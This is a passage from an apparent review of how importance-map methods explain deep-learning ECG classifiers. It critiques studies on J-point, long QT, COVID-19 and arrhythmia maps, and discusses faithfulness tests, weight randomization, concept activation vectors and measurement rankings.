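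No method was consistently best, though some were clearly worse than others, and the best choice depended on the measurement. A method that marks the ends of the QT interval well may therefore fail on the J point. Storås and colleagues also found considerable disagreement between the experts and the disturbance test, which is somewhat surprising because the networks were trained to do something a textbook defines exactly. One possible reason, suggested by the J-point network, is that an expert would probably look for a mark at the J point, while marks on the QRS complex would also score well on the disturbance test.

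*QTcNet* estimates the corrected QT interval, which is measured without the J point. Its integrated gradients maps don't peak at the J point, so the method doesn't highlight every sharp bend in the trace. But the voltage at a normal J point is close to zero, so integrated gradients could also show no peak there for a network that did use it.

### The R wave's downslope, or the J point after it?

Hicks and colleagues also trained a network to tell men's ECGs from women's, which cardiologists can hardly do. The network was right 89% of the time, and its maps were brightest on the QRS complex, especially the downward slope of the R wave. The researchers present this slope as a new clue to how men's and women's hearts differ.

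The J point comes at the end of the QRS complex, perhaps 50 ms after the R peak. Its height differs between the sexes, which is why men and women have separate infarction thresholds. Because the filters are 100 ms long and the maps are averaged over the leads, it is hard to rule out that some of the brightness on the slope comes from the J point.

The follow-up tests don't separate the effect of the J point from that of the slope. Accuracy fell to 62% without the QRS complex, but removing the complex also seems to stop a network from finding the J point. A simple statistical model that used QRS duration and the heights and timing of the R and S waves was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for QRS duration alone. This supports a small contribution from the slope but leaves most of the network's advantage unexplained. Adding J-point height to that model would have been an easy way to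 test the J point's contribution.

### Long QT syndrome, scored by part of the beat

In congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited fault delays the recharging of the ventricles. It usually causes a long QT interval and an abnormal T wave, so one would expect importance after the J point. In *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features*, Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise three genetic types, using 458 patients with confirmed mutations and 10,000 controls. The networks had AUROCs of about 0.9. They then used a variant of Grad-CAM on 100 correctly classified control ECGs to compare importance in three parts of the beat.

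The QRS complex scored highest for all three types, and its first half scored higher than its second. Aufiero and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the mutations may also alter how the ventricles activate. They found that the QRS complex was 0.17 to 0.25 mV lower in patients than in controls.

There are more ordinary explanations. Maps for networks that only measure the QT interval also highlight the onset of the QRS complex, where the interval starts. The interval's other end fell at the edge of the region that Aufiero and colleagues scored, because their window for the ST segment and T wave stops 380 ms after the R peak. If the QRS complex starts 40 ms before the R peak, the T wave ends about 370 ms after the peak in a control with the group's average corrected QT of 411 ms and a heart rate of 60 beats per minute. A slightly longer QT interval would put the end of the T wave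 outside the window.

The QRS window runs from 40 ms before the R peak to 60 ms after it. If the researchers split it at its midpoint, the "first half" includes the R peak. The J point usually falls in the second half, so any importance there counts towards the QRS complex. However, the researchers took the highest value in each window, which should have favoured the ST-T window because it is three times as long. The QRS complex still scored higher.

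Their map is more precise in time than most because it comes from the network's first layer. Pooling made deeper layers difficult to trace back to the ECG. But a first layer detects simple patterns such as steep edges, and the QRS complex has the steepest edges on the trace, so the map has much less connection to the network's final decision.

The choice of controls could also have made low QRS voltage informative. Aufiero and colleagues used only controls whose ECGs the machine's software had labelled normal. Such software can flag low QRS voltage as a finding, which would remove low-voltage ECGs from the control group but not from the patients. The second hospital, in Leuven, selected its controls the same way, so the good results there don't rule this out. The researchers note that they had no data on body mass index, and obesity lowers QRS voltage.

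### J-point elevation on a COVID-19 map

In *COV-ECGNET*, Rahman, Akinbi and colleagues (2022) claim more from much coarser maps. They trained networks on 1,937 images of ECG printouts from Pakistani hospitals, 250 of them from patients with COVID-19. The best three-class network separated COVID-19, normal ECGs and other heart conditions with 97.4% accuracy. They made heat maps with Score-CAM, which is similar to Grad-CAM but weights each channel by its effect on the class score instead of by a gradient. They report that sample images show ST-segment and J-point elevation, which they mark with red arrows, and conclude that the network learns from the relevant parts of the trace.

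The network received images only 224 pixels wide, as in the study by Tahsin and colleagues, and this is too coarse to separate the J point from the points next to it. If the page is about 200 mm tall, a J-point elevation of 1 mm is about one pixel high. The heat map also can't show elevation, which a person sees only in the trace underneath.

The infarction example is also limited by the three-class task, which grouped infarctions with abnormal heartbeats and old infarctions. The network never had to distinguish an infarction from an abnormal heartbeat, so colour near a raised J point in one infarction image is weak evidence of what defines that class.

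J-point elevation is unlikely to explain how the three-class network recognised all 250 COVID-19 images. Rahman and colleagues cite an early report from China in which at most 27.8% of patients had a raised troponin level, so most people with COVID-19 seem to have no measurable heart injury. The network must therefore have used something much more common than heart injury. It may have used a fast heart rate, or some difference in how isolation wards and cardiac units recorded or scanned their ECGs. The researchers didn't measure how much of the colour fell on any part of the beat, so their maps can't distinguish these possibilities.

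### What the non-specific label covers

Precise timing matters less for non-specific ST-T changes, a catch-all label that readers tend to apply last. It can cover mild ischaemia, the effects of digoxin (a heart drug that makes the ST segment sag) and low potassium, which flattens the T wave. T waves also change with posture and fast breathing in healthy people.

The same trace can therefore get different labels. A cardiologist who knows that the patient takes digoxin may write "digitalis effect", and one who doesn't may write "non-specific". The network's only input is the trace, so no map could show why the labels differ. PTB-XL's broad class of ST-T changes includes non-specific changes, ischaemia, digitalis effect and long QT, and a network trained on the five broad diagnoses isn't trained to distinguish them.

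A single reference mask can't fit the label "non-specific ST-T changes". One patient might have an ST segment 0.3 mm below the baseline in V5 and V6, and another a flat T wave in I and aVL. If the mask covered only the ST segment, a perfect map for the second patient would be scored as completely wrong. A mask from the J point to the end of the T wave would cover both findings, but it would take up about 36% of an average beat in PTB-XL, and a map that highlighted the second patient's normal ST segment and ignored the flat T wave would still get full credit.

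The label "non-specific" depends partly on the absence of other findings. *Signal or noise?* notes that ST elevation in V2 and V3 may be harmless alone but suggests ischaemia alongside Q waves or opposite changes in other leads. It also notes that importance scores treat each feature as if it contributed independently. A network might use the QRS complex to rule out Q waves or bundle branch block before assigning the label, and importance on the QRS complex would then be legitimate.

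### A label with an upper limit

Most diagnoses become more likely as their sign gets larger. A non-specific change stops being non-specific once it is large enough, and this can make importance scores misleading even when the method works exactly as designed. Suppose a classifier uses only the depth of ST depression. Its score rises from 0 to 1 as the depth goes from 0 to 0.25 mm, then falls back to 0 at 0.5 mm, the threshold for acute ischaemia. Taking the depth as the input, the methods give:

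| Depth | Classifier's score | Plain gradient, per mm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients from no depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 mm | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 mm | 0.8 | −4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 mm | 0.4 | −4 | −1.6 | 0.4 |

The patients with 0.2 and 0.3 mm of depression have nearly identical ECGs and the same score, but their gradients have opposite signs. In a gradient × input map, the ST segment therefore appears as evidence for the label in one patient and strong evidence against it in the other. Averaged over the four patients, the plain gradient is zero, so a group map would leave the ST segment blank although the classifier uses nothing else. Averaging absolute values would prevent the cancellation. Integrated gradients handles this example well.

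### Maps of ST-T changes

The health check-up study on myocardial ischaemia risk comes closest to testing this class. But it describes the Grad-CAM maps for ST-T changes and infarctions together, so we can't tell whether the highlighted areas matched each patient's own abnormality.

Maps also highlight the ST segment and T wave for labels other than non-specific ST-T changes. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, reports that maps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, concentrate on this region. The maps of the network that predicted troponin did too.

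A fairer test would use a separate mask for each ECG. Cardiologists would mark the wave and leads they based the label on, much as the experts did for Dobiczek and colleagues. With enough non-specific cases, researchers could check whether the importance moves from the ST segment to the T wave when the abnormality does.

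## Does the highlighted region drive the model's output?

To test whether an importance map is faithful to the model, researchers have to change either the ECG or the network. They can alter the highlighted part of the ECG and check whether the network's output changes, or randomize the network's weights and check whether the map changes.

Each approach has several versions, which can give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes removing the highest-scoring inputs and measuring how far the output falls, or keeping only those inputs and measuring how much of the output remains. Some researchers check whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients passes that check by construction, so passing it is little evidence that the highlighted region drives the output.

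### Ninety networks and twelve methods

Arends and colleagues published the largest test on ECGs, *Signal or noise?*, in March 2026. They used 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients at the university hospital in Utrecht and reduced each recording to a median beat in eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6). Leaving out III, aVR, aVL and aVF avoids having the same signal in several limb leads.

The study used nine common diagnoses that are easy to classify automatically: normal sinus rhythm, sinus rhythm that is too slow or too fast, atrial fibrillation, first-degree AV block, right and left bundle branch block, low QRS voltage, and left ventricular hypertrophy. The list doesn't include infarction, atrial enlargement or non-specific ST-T changes, so the results are only indirect evidence about those. A median beat also contains no rhythm, so the networks for atrial fibrillation and for slow and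 fast heart rates had to rely on the shape and timing of a single beat.

For each of nine diagnoses, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The researchers then applied 12 explanation methods to the 90 networks, using 1,351 test ECGs from 250 patients, and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

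### Do other methods and retrained networks give the same map?

Arends and colleagues first compared the maps that different methods produced for the same network and ECG. They smoothed each map and correlated pairs of maps across all time points and leads. Methods with similar formulas tended to produce similar maps. The plain gradient correlated most strongly with SmoothGrad, and correlations among methods that compare the ECG with a reference signal ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were low. Grad-CAM and related methods mostly correlated below 0.10 even with each other.

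Low agreement between methods doesn't prove that a method is wrong. For the toy patient with ST elevation, the plain gradient and gradient × input scores have a correlation of −0.43, although both describe the classifier correctly. Arends and colleagues therefore treat this comparison as a measure of similarity, not faithfulness. But a paper that uses only one method shows just one of several quite different maps.

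They also compared maps from the ten networks for each diagnosis. If the maps disagree, a hospital could retrain its classifier on the same data and get similar diagnoses but different maps. The average correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, and between 0.41 and 0.65 for most other methods. Grad-CAM's agreement varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

Averaged over all methods, agreement was highest for AV block (0.62) and lowest for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy (both 0.54). One possible reason is that AV block shows only in the PR interval, while the height of the QRS complex can be read from many leads, so different networks may use different leads.

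Some of the disagreement between retrained networks may therefore reflect real differences in what they use. One network might detect left bundle branch block from the width of the QRS complex and another from the shape of the T wave, and faithful maps of the two should differ. High agreement also doesn't make a method faithful. If we used the voltage itself as the map, the map would be the same for every network, and its correlation across the ten networks would be exactly 1. Still, a map of one network is weak evidence of what another uses, even when both learned from the same ECGs.

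### Scrambling the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should destroy it. Arends and colleagues randomized the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and correlated each new map with the original. To save computing time, they tested only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation.

The correlations fell for every method within the first three steps, at about the same rate as the network's AUROC. Most ended near zero. The correlations for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation fell more slowly, and some correlation remained even after every layer was random. The researchers conclude that these three methods don't depend entirely on what the network learned.

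That concern is fair, but the signs of the scores may explain part of the difference between methods. Suppose scrambling changes the slope at the R peak from 0.5 to −0.5. With gradient × input, the score of a 1.5 mV peak goes from 0.75 to −0.75. The R peak is still the most prominent part of the map, but the two scores count as opposites in the correlation. With random signs across thousands of samples, the correlation is near zero even if both maps have their largest absolute scores on the same tall waves. Gradient × input can therefore pass this test and still have a strong amplitude bias.

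Absolute values can't cancel in this way, and Captum, the software used in the study, returns the plain gradient as an absolute value by default. The plain gradient's maps may stay somewhat correlated after scrambling because even a random network responds more to some parts of a beat than to others. This would be a real weakness of the plain gradient, but signed methods could have the same weakness without the test revealing it. The pattern that survived scrambling may also partly explain SmoothGrad's high agreement across retrained networks.

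A more informative test is to make a known change to what a network has learned. Zannini, Hammer and colleagues did this in *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*. They trained a network to estimate how much the intervals between beats vary, then retrained it to detect atrial fibrillation while keeping some of its layers fixed. The maps, which they made with deep Taylor decomposition, should then give more importance to the R peaks.

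With eight layers fixed, the prepared network gave R peaks a median relevance of 13.1, compared with 5.4 for a network without this preparation. Another network, which first learned to find P waves, gave them up to 128% more relevance in recordings without fibrillation. The maps reflected a change that the researchers had made on purpose, which is better evidence than a map that loses its structure when the weights are random. But the clearer maps came with lower accuracy. The rhythm network was right in 95.2% of test cases with three layers fixed and in only 87.0% with eight.

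### Altering the highlighted samples

The last experiment in *Signal or noise?* tests this most directly. For each method, Arends and colleagues altered the 1% of samples with the largest absolute scores, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the ECG. The faster the AUROC fell, the more the network seemed to depend on the samples the method had picked.

| Method that chose the samples | AUROC with 30% altered |
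|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLiftSHAP | About 0.65 |
| Most others | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Without the samples that SmoothGrad highlighted, the networks did no better than guessing, but they still did well without those that Grad-CAM highlighted. Taken at face value, this means Grad-CAM mostly highlights parts of the beat that the networks don't need.

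The result depends on how Arends and colleagues altered the samples. They replaced each one with a value on a straight line between its neighbours, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise is meant to keep networks from learning to recognise the filled-in samples. However, they didn't retrain their networks on altered ECGs, so the networks couldn't have learned this, and the noise may have done damage of its own.

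If the 0.25 is in millivolts, the noise is more than twice as large as the ST elevation that, in most leads, suggests a heart attack. The paper's methods section suggests that the researchers added the noise to the signal, but a figure caption describes multiplying by it. Multiplying would hardly change a normal ST segment, which is close to zero, so altering that segment would have little effect even if the network relied on it heavily.

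### Is scattered noise worse than a missing stretch?

The top 30% of samples form very different patterns in Grad-CAM and gradient maps. A Grad-CAM map has only about 19 values per median beat, shared by all leads, so its top 30% is a few continuous stretches. The top 30% of a speckled gradient map is many small groups and single samples, spread over the beat and the leads.

For a single sample, the straight line between its neighbours nearly restores the original voltage, so the noise causes almost all of the change. The line erases whole waves when it replaces a continuous stretch, and the noise adds further change. Even so, the network's design suggests that replacing a continuous stretch does no more harm.

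Each filter in the first layer covers seven samples in all eight leads, or 56 voltages. If the altered 30% were scattered at random, the chance that a filter would cover only original voltages would be 0.7 to the power of 56, or about two in a billion. If the same 30% formed one continuous stretch, roughly 70% of the filter positions would cover only original voltages. The networks were trained on median beats, which contain little noise, so they had not learned to ignore it. Real gradient maps are somewhere between scattered and continuous, but the test probably still favours them over Grad-CAM.

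SmoothGrad's maps are less speckled than the plain gradient's, yet changing the samples they highlight did more damage, so scatter can't be the whole explanation. A control with randomly chosen samples would show how much damage scattered noise does by itself, but Arends and colleagues don't report one.

Goettling, Hammer and colleagues ran such controls in *xECGArch*, on networks that detect atrial fibrillation from lead II. Replacing random samples with a straight line between their neighbours barely affected the networks' performance until about 70% of the recording had been replaced, whereas setting random samples to zero reduced it from the start. Scattered changes therefore do harm mainly when they add sudden jumps to the trace, as the noise in the Utrecht test does.

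### One pair of networks, two winners

Goettling and colleagues also used these two kinds of alteration to compare 13 explanation methods. One of their networks looks at 0.6 seconds of the trace at a time and the other at the full ten seconds. They altered samples in order of importance and measured how quickly the networks' error rose. A higher score means that the error rose sooner:

| Method | Short-term, straight line | Short-term, zero | Long-term, straight line | Long-term, zero |
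|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.546 | 0.209 | 0.817 | 0.306 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.248 | 0.261 | 0.852 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 0.427 | 0.232 | 0.601 | 0.297 |
| Gradient × input | 0.270 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.712 |
| Random order | 0.129 | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.303 |

The best-performing method depended on what replaced the parts of the ECG marked as important, even though the networks, recordings and importance maps stayed the same. When straight lines replaced them, deep Taylor decomposition had the best average over the two networks. When zeros replaced them, gradient × input performed best on both networks, and deep Taylor decomposition did no better than replacing parts in random order.

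The toy classifier shows why this can happen. Suppose we disturb one voltage at a time, either by adding 0.25 mV or by setting it to zero:

| Input | Plain gradient | Change in output from 0.25 mV | Gradient × input | Change in output from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R peak, 1.5 mV | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ST sample, 0.1 mV | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T peak, 0.3 mV | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

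In the linear toy example, adding a fixed amount of noise to an input changes the output in proportion to the plain gradient, while zeroing the input changes it by exactly gradient × input. Each test therefore favours the method whose formula matches the disturbance, and both rankings are correct because the tests measure different things. Real networks aren't linear, so the match is less exact, and gradient × input did as well as the plain gradient in the Utrecht noise test. Still, the toy example is consistent with gradient × input doing best under zeroing, and it may help explain why SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the ECG, did so well under noise.

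Goettling and colleagues prefer the straight-line test because it does so little harm when applied to random samples. Setting samples to zero was especially disruptive in their study because they had rescaled every recording to run from 0 to 1. Zero was therefore the lowest voltage in the recording rather than the baseline, and zeroing scattered samples covered the trace in downward spikes.

The straight-line test has the opposite bias. It favours methods that highlight continuous stretches, which probably helped Grad-CAM+. If a method marked every other sample of a P wave, replacing those samples with straight lines would leave the wave almost intact, and the method would get a low score even if the network used only that wave.

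Neither alteration can turn one diagnosis into another. Erasing f waves doesn't put P waves in their place, so a network may still detect atrial fibrillation. Goettling and colleagues suggest that an ideal test would swap the highlighted features between the ECGs of patients and healthy people, replacing f waves with P waves and vice versa.

Researchers who study image classifiers have the same difficulty. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of alteration in its evaluation because earlier work had found that such scores can depend on which kind is used. Using at least two seems sensible for ECGs too.

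### Why four comparisons favour different methods

Four studies have compared explanation methods on ECGs in some depth, and each favours a different one:

| Study | Task | Yardstick | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Signal or noise?* | Nine diagnoses from a median beat in eight leads | Loss of AUROC after altering the top 30% of samples | SmoothGrad |
| Suh and colleagues | Premature beats in eight seconds of one lead | Overlap with the abnormal beat; loss of confidence after flattening short windows | Grad-CAM |
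| Wagner and colleagues | Height of a P, R or T wave in twelve leads | Importance on the correct wave and lead | Plain gradient |
| Gumpfer and colleagues | AV block, ischaemia and bundle branch blocks | Lowest share of importance in the guideline region, relative to chance | LRP-ε with SIGN |

Arends and colleagues don't recommend SmoothGrad, which did poorly when they scrambled the network. They advise caution with all 12 methods.

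The evidence for Grad-CAM comes from a task that suits it. Suh and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a recording contained a premature beat from the atria or the ventricles. Every beat in their dataset was labeled, so they knew which were abnormal. For each recording, they selected as many of the highest-scoring samples on the map as there were samples in the abnormal beats. They then divided the number of samples in both sets by the number in at least one set. Grad-CAM scored 0.48 and integrated gradients 0.22, compared with 0.11 for a random map.

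This measure rewards maps that highlight the whole abnormal beat, including its flat parts. Suppose a recording of 2,049 samples contains one abnormal beat of 200 samples, and the network uses only 30 samfrom that beat's QRS complex. A perfectly faithful map would mark only those 30. The other 170 of the top 200 samples would be chosen arbitrarily, because all the remaining samples score zero. The expected overlap is about 0.12, compared with 0.05 for a random map and 1 for a map that highlights the whole beat evenly. Grad-CAM therefore benefits from highlighting broad patches, and its inability to tell leads apart does not matter when there is only one lead.

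Suh and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They flattened 64 ms windows of the signal to their mean, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves as the model's confidence fell. Grad-CAM scored 0.888, integrated gradients 0.885 and gradient × input 0.875, so Grad-CAM's large lead in the overall ranking comes from locating the beat. The plain gradient scored 0.346. Flattening a window removes the most signal where the trace is tall and steep, which favours methods that take wave height into account.

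The plain gradient and guided backpropagation have identical results to four decimal places on all three of the study's measures, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Two different methods are unlikely to match so closely by chance, and the software may have run the plain gradient both times. Suh, Kim and colleagues published a longer evaluation in 2024, *Visual interpretation of deep learning model in ECG classification*.

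The four rankings are also hard to compare because the studies didn't test most of the best methods against each other. Only Gumpfer and colleagues tested SIGN, and they left out Grad-CAM. Neither Suh and colleagues nor Wagner and colleagues included SmoothGrad. Only the plain gradient and integrated gradients appear in all four studies. The plain gradient did better in three of them, though only slightly in the worst-case ranking by Gumpfer and colleagues. The exception is the study of premature beats, where an abnormal ventricular beat is often the tallest part of the trace.

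The Grad-CAM result in that study does little to show whether a network used the ST segment or the Q wave, because finding the right beat among eight or ten is a much coarser task than finding the right part of a beat. The other three studies are closer to the clinical question, but two of them measure whether importance falls where the researchers expect it, and only the Utrecht study alters the ECG.

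### An arrhythmia classifier whose maps passed

Fatima, Abadian and colleagues tested their importance maps in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, the 2026 study that found 61.4% of the importance in the QRS complex. Their network sorts single heartbeats into five classes. When they deleted the 20% of samples with the highest scores, the network's confidence fell by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when they deleted random samples. Restoring only the top 30% brought back 91.3% of the original confidence. After they scrambled the network's weights, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.18.

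These are good results, and few ECG studies report similar ones. But deleting random samples is a weak baseline. A 100 ms QRS complex takes up 19% of each heartbeat, which lasts about 519 ms, so deleting the top 20% from a map that gives the QRS complex the highest scores removes most of the complex. Deleting the 20% of samples with the largest voltages might do nearly the same without any explanation method. If that also cut the network's confidence by about 40%, the test would show that the network relies on the QRS complex, as expected for a classifier of abnormal beats, but not that the maps add anything.

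The researchers used both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients but reported one set of results, without making clear which method it describes. Noise in the ECG lowered the QRS share only from 61.4% to 58.9%. The maps are therefore stable, but a map that simply followed the voltage would be stable too.

A fairer control for any ECG map would be a competing explanation, such as the tallest samples, the steepest samples or another wave of the same length. Hicks and colleagues came close to this by removing one wave at a time from the input to networks that measure intervals and wave heights. Their test doesn't measure the importance of single samples, but a cardiologist can use it to see whether the network needs the P wave.

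### How often researchers test their explanations

Most studies don't test their maps. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 studies that explained a model of heart data, found by searching four databases up to August 2023. ECGs and health records were the most common types of data. In 43% of the studies, the researchers didn't evaluate the explanations. In another 37%, they compared them with earlier publications. About one in nine studies used a quantitative measure, and about as many asked experts to assess the explanations.

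Even the quantitative measures mostly did not test faithfulness. Some compared maps with regions experts had marked, and others compared one explanation method with another. Salih and colleagues mention only two studies that removed the highest-scoring features to see whether the model got worse, and two more that shuffled or covered them.

More recent work often still relies on inspection. In *ECG-XPLAIM*, Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect several rhythm and conduction disorders and assessed their Grad-CAM maps by examining which parts of the trace stood out. They included misclassified recordings, which many studies leave out. They compared their networks' accuracy with that of three other models, using confidence intervals and significance tests, but they describe no comparable measurement for the maps.

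Comparing a map with earlier publications is a particularly weak check, because researchers can choose the publications after seeing the map. Salih and colleagues warn of this, and it seems to matter. Among all the studies that evaluated their explanations, Salih and colleagues found only one whose maps contradicted earlier findings, the long QT study by Aufiero and colleagues.

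## Which property of the highlighted region does the model use?

An importance map can be faithful to the network and highlight the T wave without showing whether the wave's height, shape or timing mattered. *Signal or noise?* gives this example and places importance maps at level 1 on a six-level scale of explanation, from a bare prediction (level 0) to reasoning like an expert's (level 5). Showing how the output responds to a change in the ECG is level 2, and naming the clinical feature responsible is level 3.

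A small example shows why a map stays at level 1. Take a T wave of five samples, with voltages of 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 and 0 mV, and two linear classifiers:

| Classifier | Slopes at the five samples | Change in output if the wave is 10% taller | Change in output if the wave comes one sample later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects tall T waves | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Detects late T waves | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.45 |

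In absolute values, both maps highlight the T wave and differ only by a gap at the peak, which smoothing would fill. The signed slopes can show which property the model uses, but only after one chooses a change to the wave, such as making it taller or later, multiplies the slope at each point by the change there, and adds up the results.

### Changing the waveform

The most direct approach is to change one property of a wave and run the network again. The altered signal still looks like a heartbeat, unlike the signals produced by the perturbation tests that scramble or flatten highlighted samples.

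*ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure* (Raghu, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2023) compares a simple statistical model with a network that detects a wedge pressure above 18 mmHg. Wedge pressure, which doctors normally measure with a catheter, is an estimate of the pressure in the left atrium. The network used a ten-second ECG, age and sex, and had an AUROC of 0.82 on patients from the hospital where it was trained and 0.81 at a second hospital. The simple model used age, sex, heart rate and the PR, QRS and QT intervals, and had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.67, respectively. The network therefore seems to have used more than these intervals.

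The researchers first made importance maps and took the 100 highest-scoring of the 30,000 samples in each test ECG. Over 95% of these lay within the 400 ms before the next R peak. The researchers concluded that diastole, the phase in which the ventricles relax and fill, influenced the output most.

The 400 ms window covers half the time between R peaks at 75 beats per minute. It contains the flat stretch after the T wave, the P wave, the PR segment and the start of the QRS complex, and at faster heart rates also part of the T wave. The result would therefore fit a network that measured the height or length of the P wave, the PR interval or the steep rise of the R wave.

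Raghu and colleagues then produced synthetic 12-lead ECGs with a mathematical model of the heartbeat and varied the height of one wave at a time. Raising the P wave increased the predicted probability of high pressure the most. Lowering the QRS complex increased it less, and changing the T wave had little effect. The experiment narrowed the explanation from half a heartbeat to one wave and showed that the wave's height mattered. It also showed the direction of each effect, which a map of absolute scores omits.

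But the experiment varied only the height of the waves. By the conventional criteria, an enlarged left atrium makes the P wave longer and an enlarged right atrium makes it taller, so a test of P-wave duration might have found an even larger effect. The ranking of the waves also depends on how much the experiment changed each one, since doubling the height of a P wave adds perhaps 0.1 mV, while doubling that of an R wave can add more than 1 mV. The researchers acknowledge that their two analyses don't fully explain what the network learned.

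The same approach would suit the ST segment. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes raising the segment or lengthening the PR interval step by step to find where a model's predictions become unreliable. Unlike an importance map, raising the J point in V4 and V5 by a quarter of a millimetre at a time could show whether an infarction classifier's output climbs near 1 mm, the clinical threshold for those leads.

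### Testing a named concept

Some clinical criteria are hard to edit into a trace because they combine several leads or waves. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, require only examples of ECGs that meet the criterion. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect ECGs that show the concept, such as a QRS complex of at least 120 ms, and a random set that don't.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the values of the neurons in one of its inner layers.
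3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using those values. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each ECG with the diagnosis of interest, compute the slope of the diagnosis score along that direction: sensitivity = (gradient of the score with respect to the layer's values) · v
5. Count the share of those ECGs with a positive sensitivity. This is the concept score.

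For example, in a layer with two neurons, a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) for one ECG give a sensitivity of 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. The sensitivity is positive, so moving this ECG's inner representation towards "wide QRS" would raise the diagnosis score. A concept score near 1 means that moving towards the concept would raise the diagnosis score for nearly every patient with the diagnosis, a concept score near 0 means that it would lower the diagnosis score for nearly all of them, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

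Wagner and colleagues applied the method to the two network designs whose infarction maps highlighted the Q wave and the early QRS complex. They trained each design ten times from different starting weights and computed ten concept vectors per network, using new random ECGs each time. This gave 100 scores for each combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They counted a result only if the linear classifier separated the two sets with more than 70% accuracy, the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25, and that range didn't include 0.5. These conditions guard against results that change when a network is retrained.

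| Concept | Rule | Effect on its own diagnosis | Effect on "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | 120 ms or more | Raises left bundle branch block | Lowers |
| Sokolow-Lyon index | R wave in V5 plus depth of S wave in V1 above 3.5 mV | Raises left ventricular hypertrophy | No consistent effect |
| Pathological Q waves | Any of three criteria from the 2018 infarction definition | Raises anterior and inferior infarction | Lowers |

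Each concept affected its own diagnosis in both designs and in nearly every layer examined. The Sokolow-Lyon index probably doesn't count against a normal ECG because many healthy people exceed its threshold.

The concept test's result for QRS width adds the most to what the maps show. For left bundle branch block, the maps were brightest at the R peak in V1, but Wagner and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from such a map whether width mattered. The concept test can also detect information that isn't tied to any part of the trace, such as sex and age. Moving the networks' internal values towards "female" raised the score for a normal ECG in both designs. In the deeper design, moving them towards "over 75" raised the scores for all the diseases considered.

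A concept vector captures everything that distinguishes the example ECGs from random ones. ECGs with a wide QRS complex often have an inverted T wave too, so a network that used only the T wave could still get a high score for "wide QRS". Comparison ECGs with similar T waves but a narrow QRS complex would help to separate the two features. The Sokolow-Lyon result is similarly ambiguous. The maps barely highlighted the S wave, and the concept test doesn't show whether it contributes, because a tall R wave in V5 may be enough to produce the result.

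The "pathological Q waves" concept is also broader than its name. One of its three criteria is a broad, dominant R wave in V1 and V2, without any Q wave. Because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every patient scores 1.

*ExECG* shows that the choice of concept can make the test almost circular. For a network that detects atrial fibrillation, the concept "atrial fibrillation" scored well above 0.5 in every layer, while "abnormal T wave" and "slow heart rate" stayed close to 0.5. This confirms that the network responds to something typical of atrial fibrillation, which was already clear from its accuracy. Separate concepts for "no P wave" and "irregular beats" would have been more informative.

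### Ranking measurements instead of samples

Another option is to give the classifier named measurements as inputs, such as PR interval or S wave depth in V1. Each importance score then applies to a named measurement, so nobody has to work out which property of a highlighted region the model used.

Mehari and colleagues ranked their 117 measurements using 20 methods and compared the rankings with the criteria in a cardiology textbook. They did this for three conditions, with equal numbers of patients and healthy people. For first-degree AV block, where the textbook lists only the PR interval, all 20 methods ranked that interval first.

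For the bundle branch blocks, the researchers scored the five measurements each method ranked highest. A textbook criterion earned five points in first place, four in second, and so on, with the total rescaled so that a top five made up entirely of textbook criteria scored 100. Here the rankings disagreed, even for a single type of model. In right bundle branch block, a small neural network classified every test case correctly, but its SHAP ranking scored 81, its LIME ranking 28 and its permutation ranking 10. Permutation shuffles one measurement at a time and records the loss of accuracy. Because so many measurements overlap, shuffling one probably has almost no effect on such a network's accuracy, so its permutation ranking may be close to arbitrary.

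For left bundle branch block, half of the methods scored exactly 33, which is the score for ranking QRS duration first, by itself. Scores rose as high as 100 when the researchers also accepted measurements that correlate strongly with a textbook criterion, mainly because the shape of the T wave then counted.

The most useful measurement can also depend on what the classifier has to rule out. In a related study, the researchers trained models to distinguish all three conditions and healthy people from one another. For left bundle branch block, the five measurements that most often ranked at the top included none of those from the simpler comparison with healthy people alone. The slope of the ST segment replaced the shape of the T wave. Part of the difference may be because the researchers didn't rescale the data in the related study.

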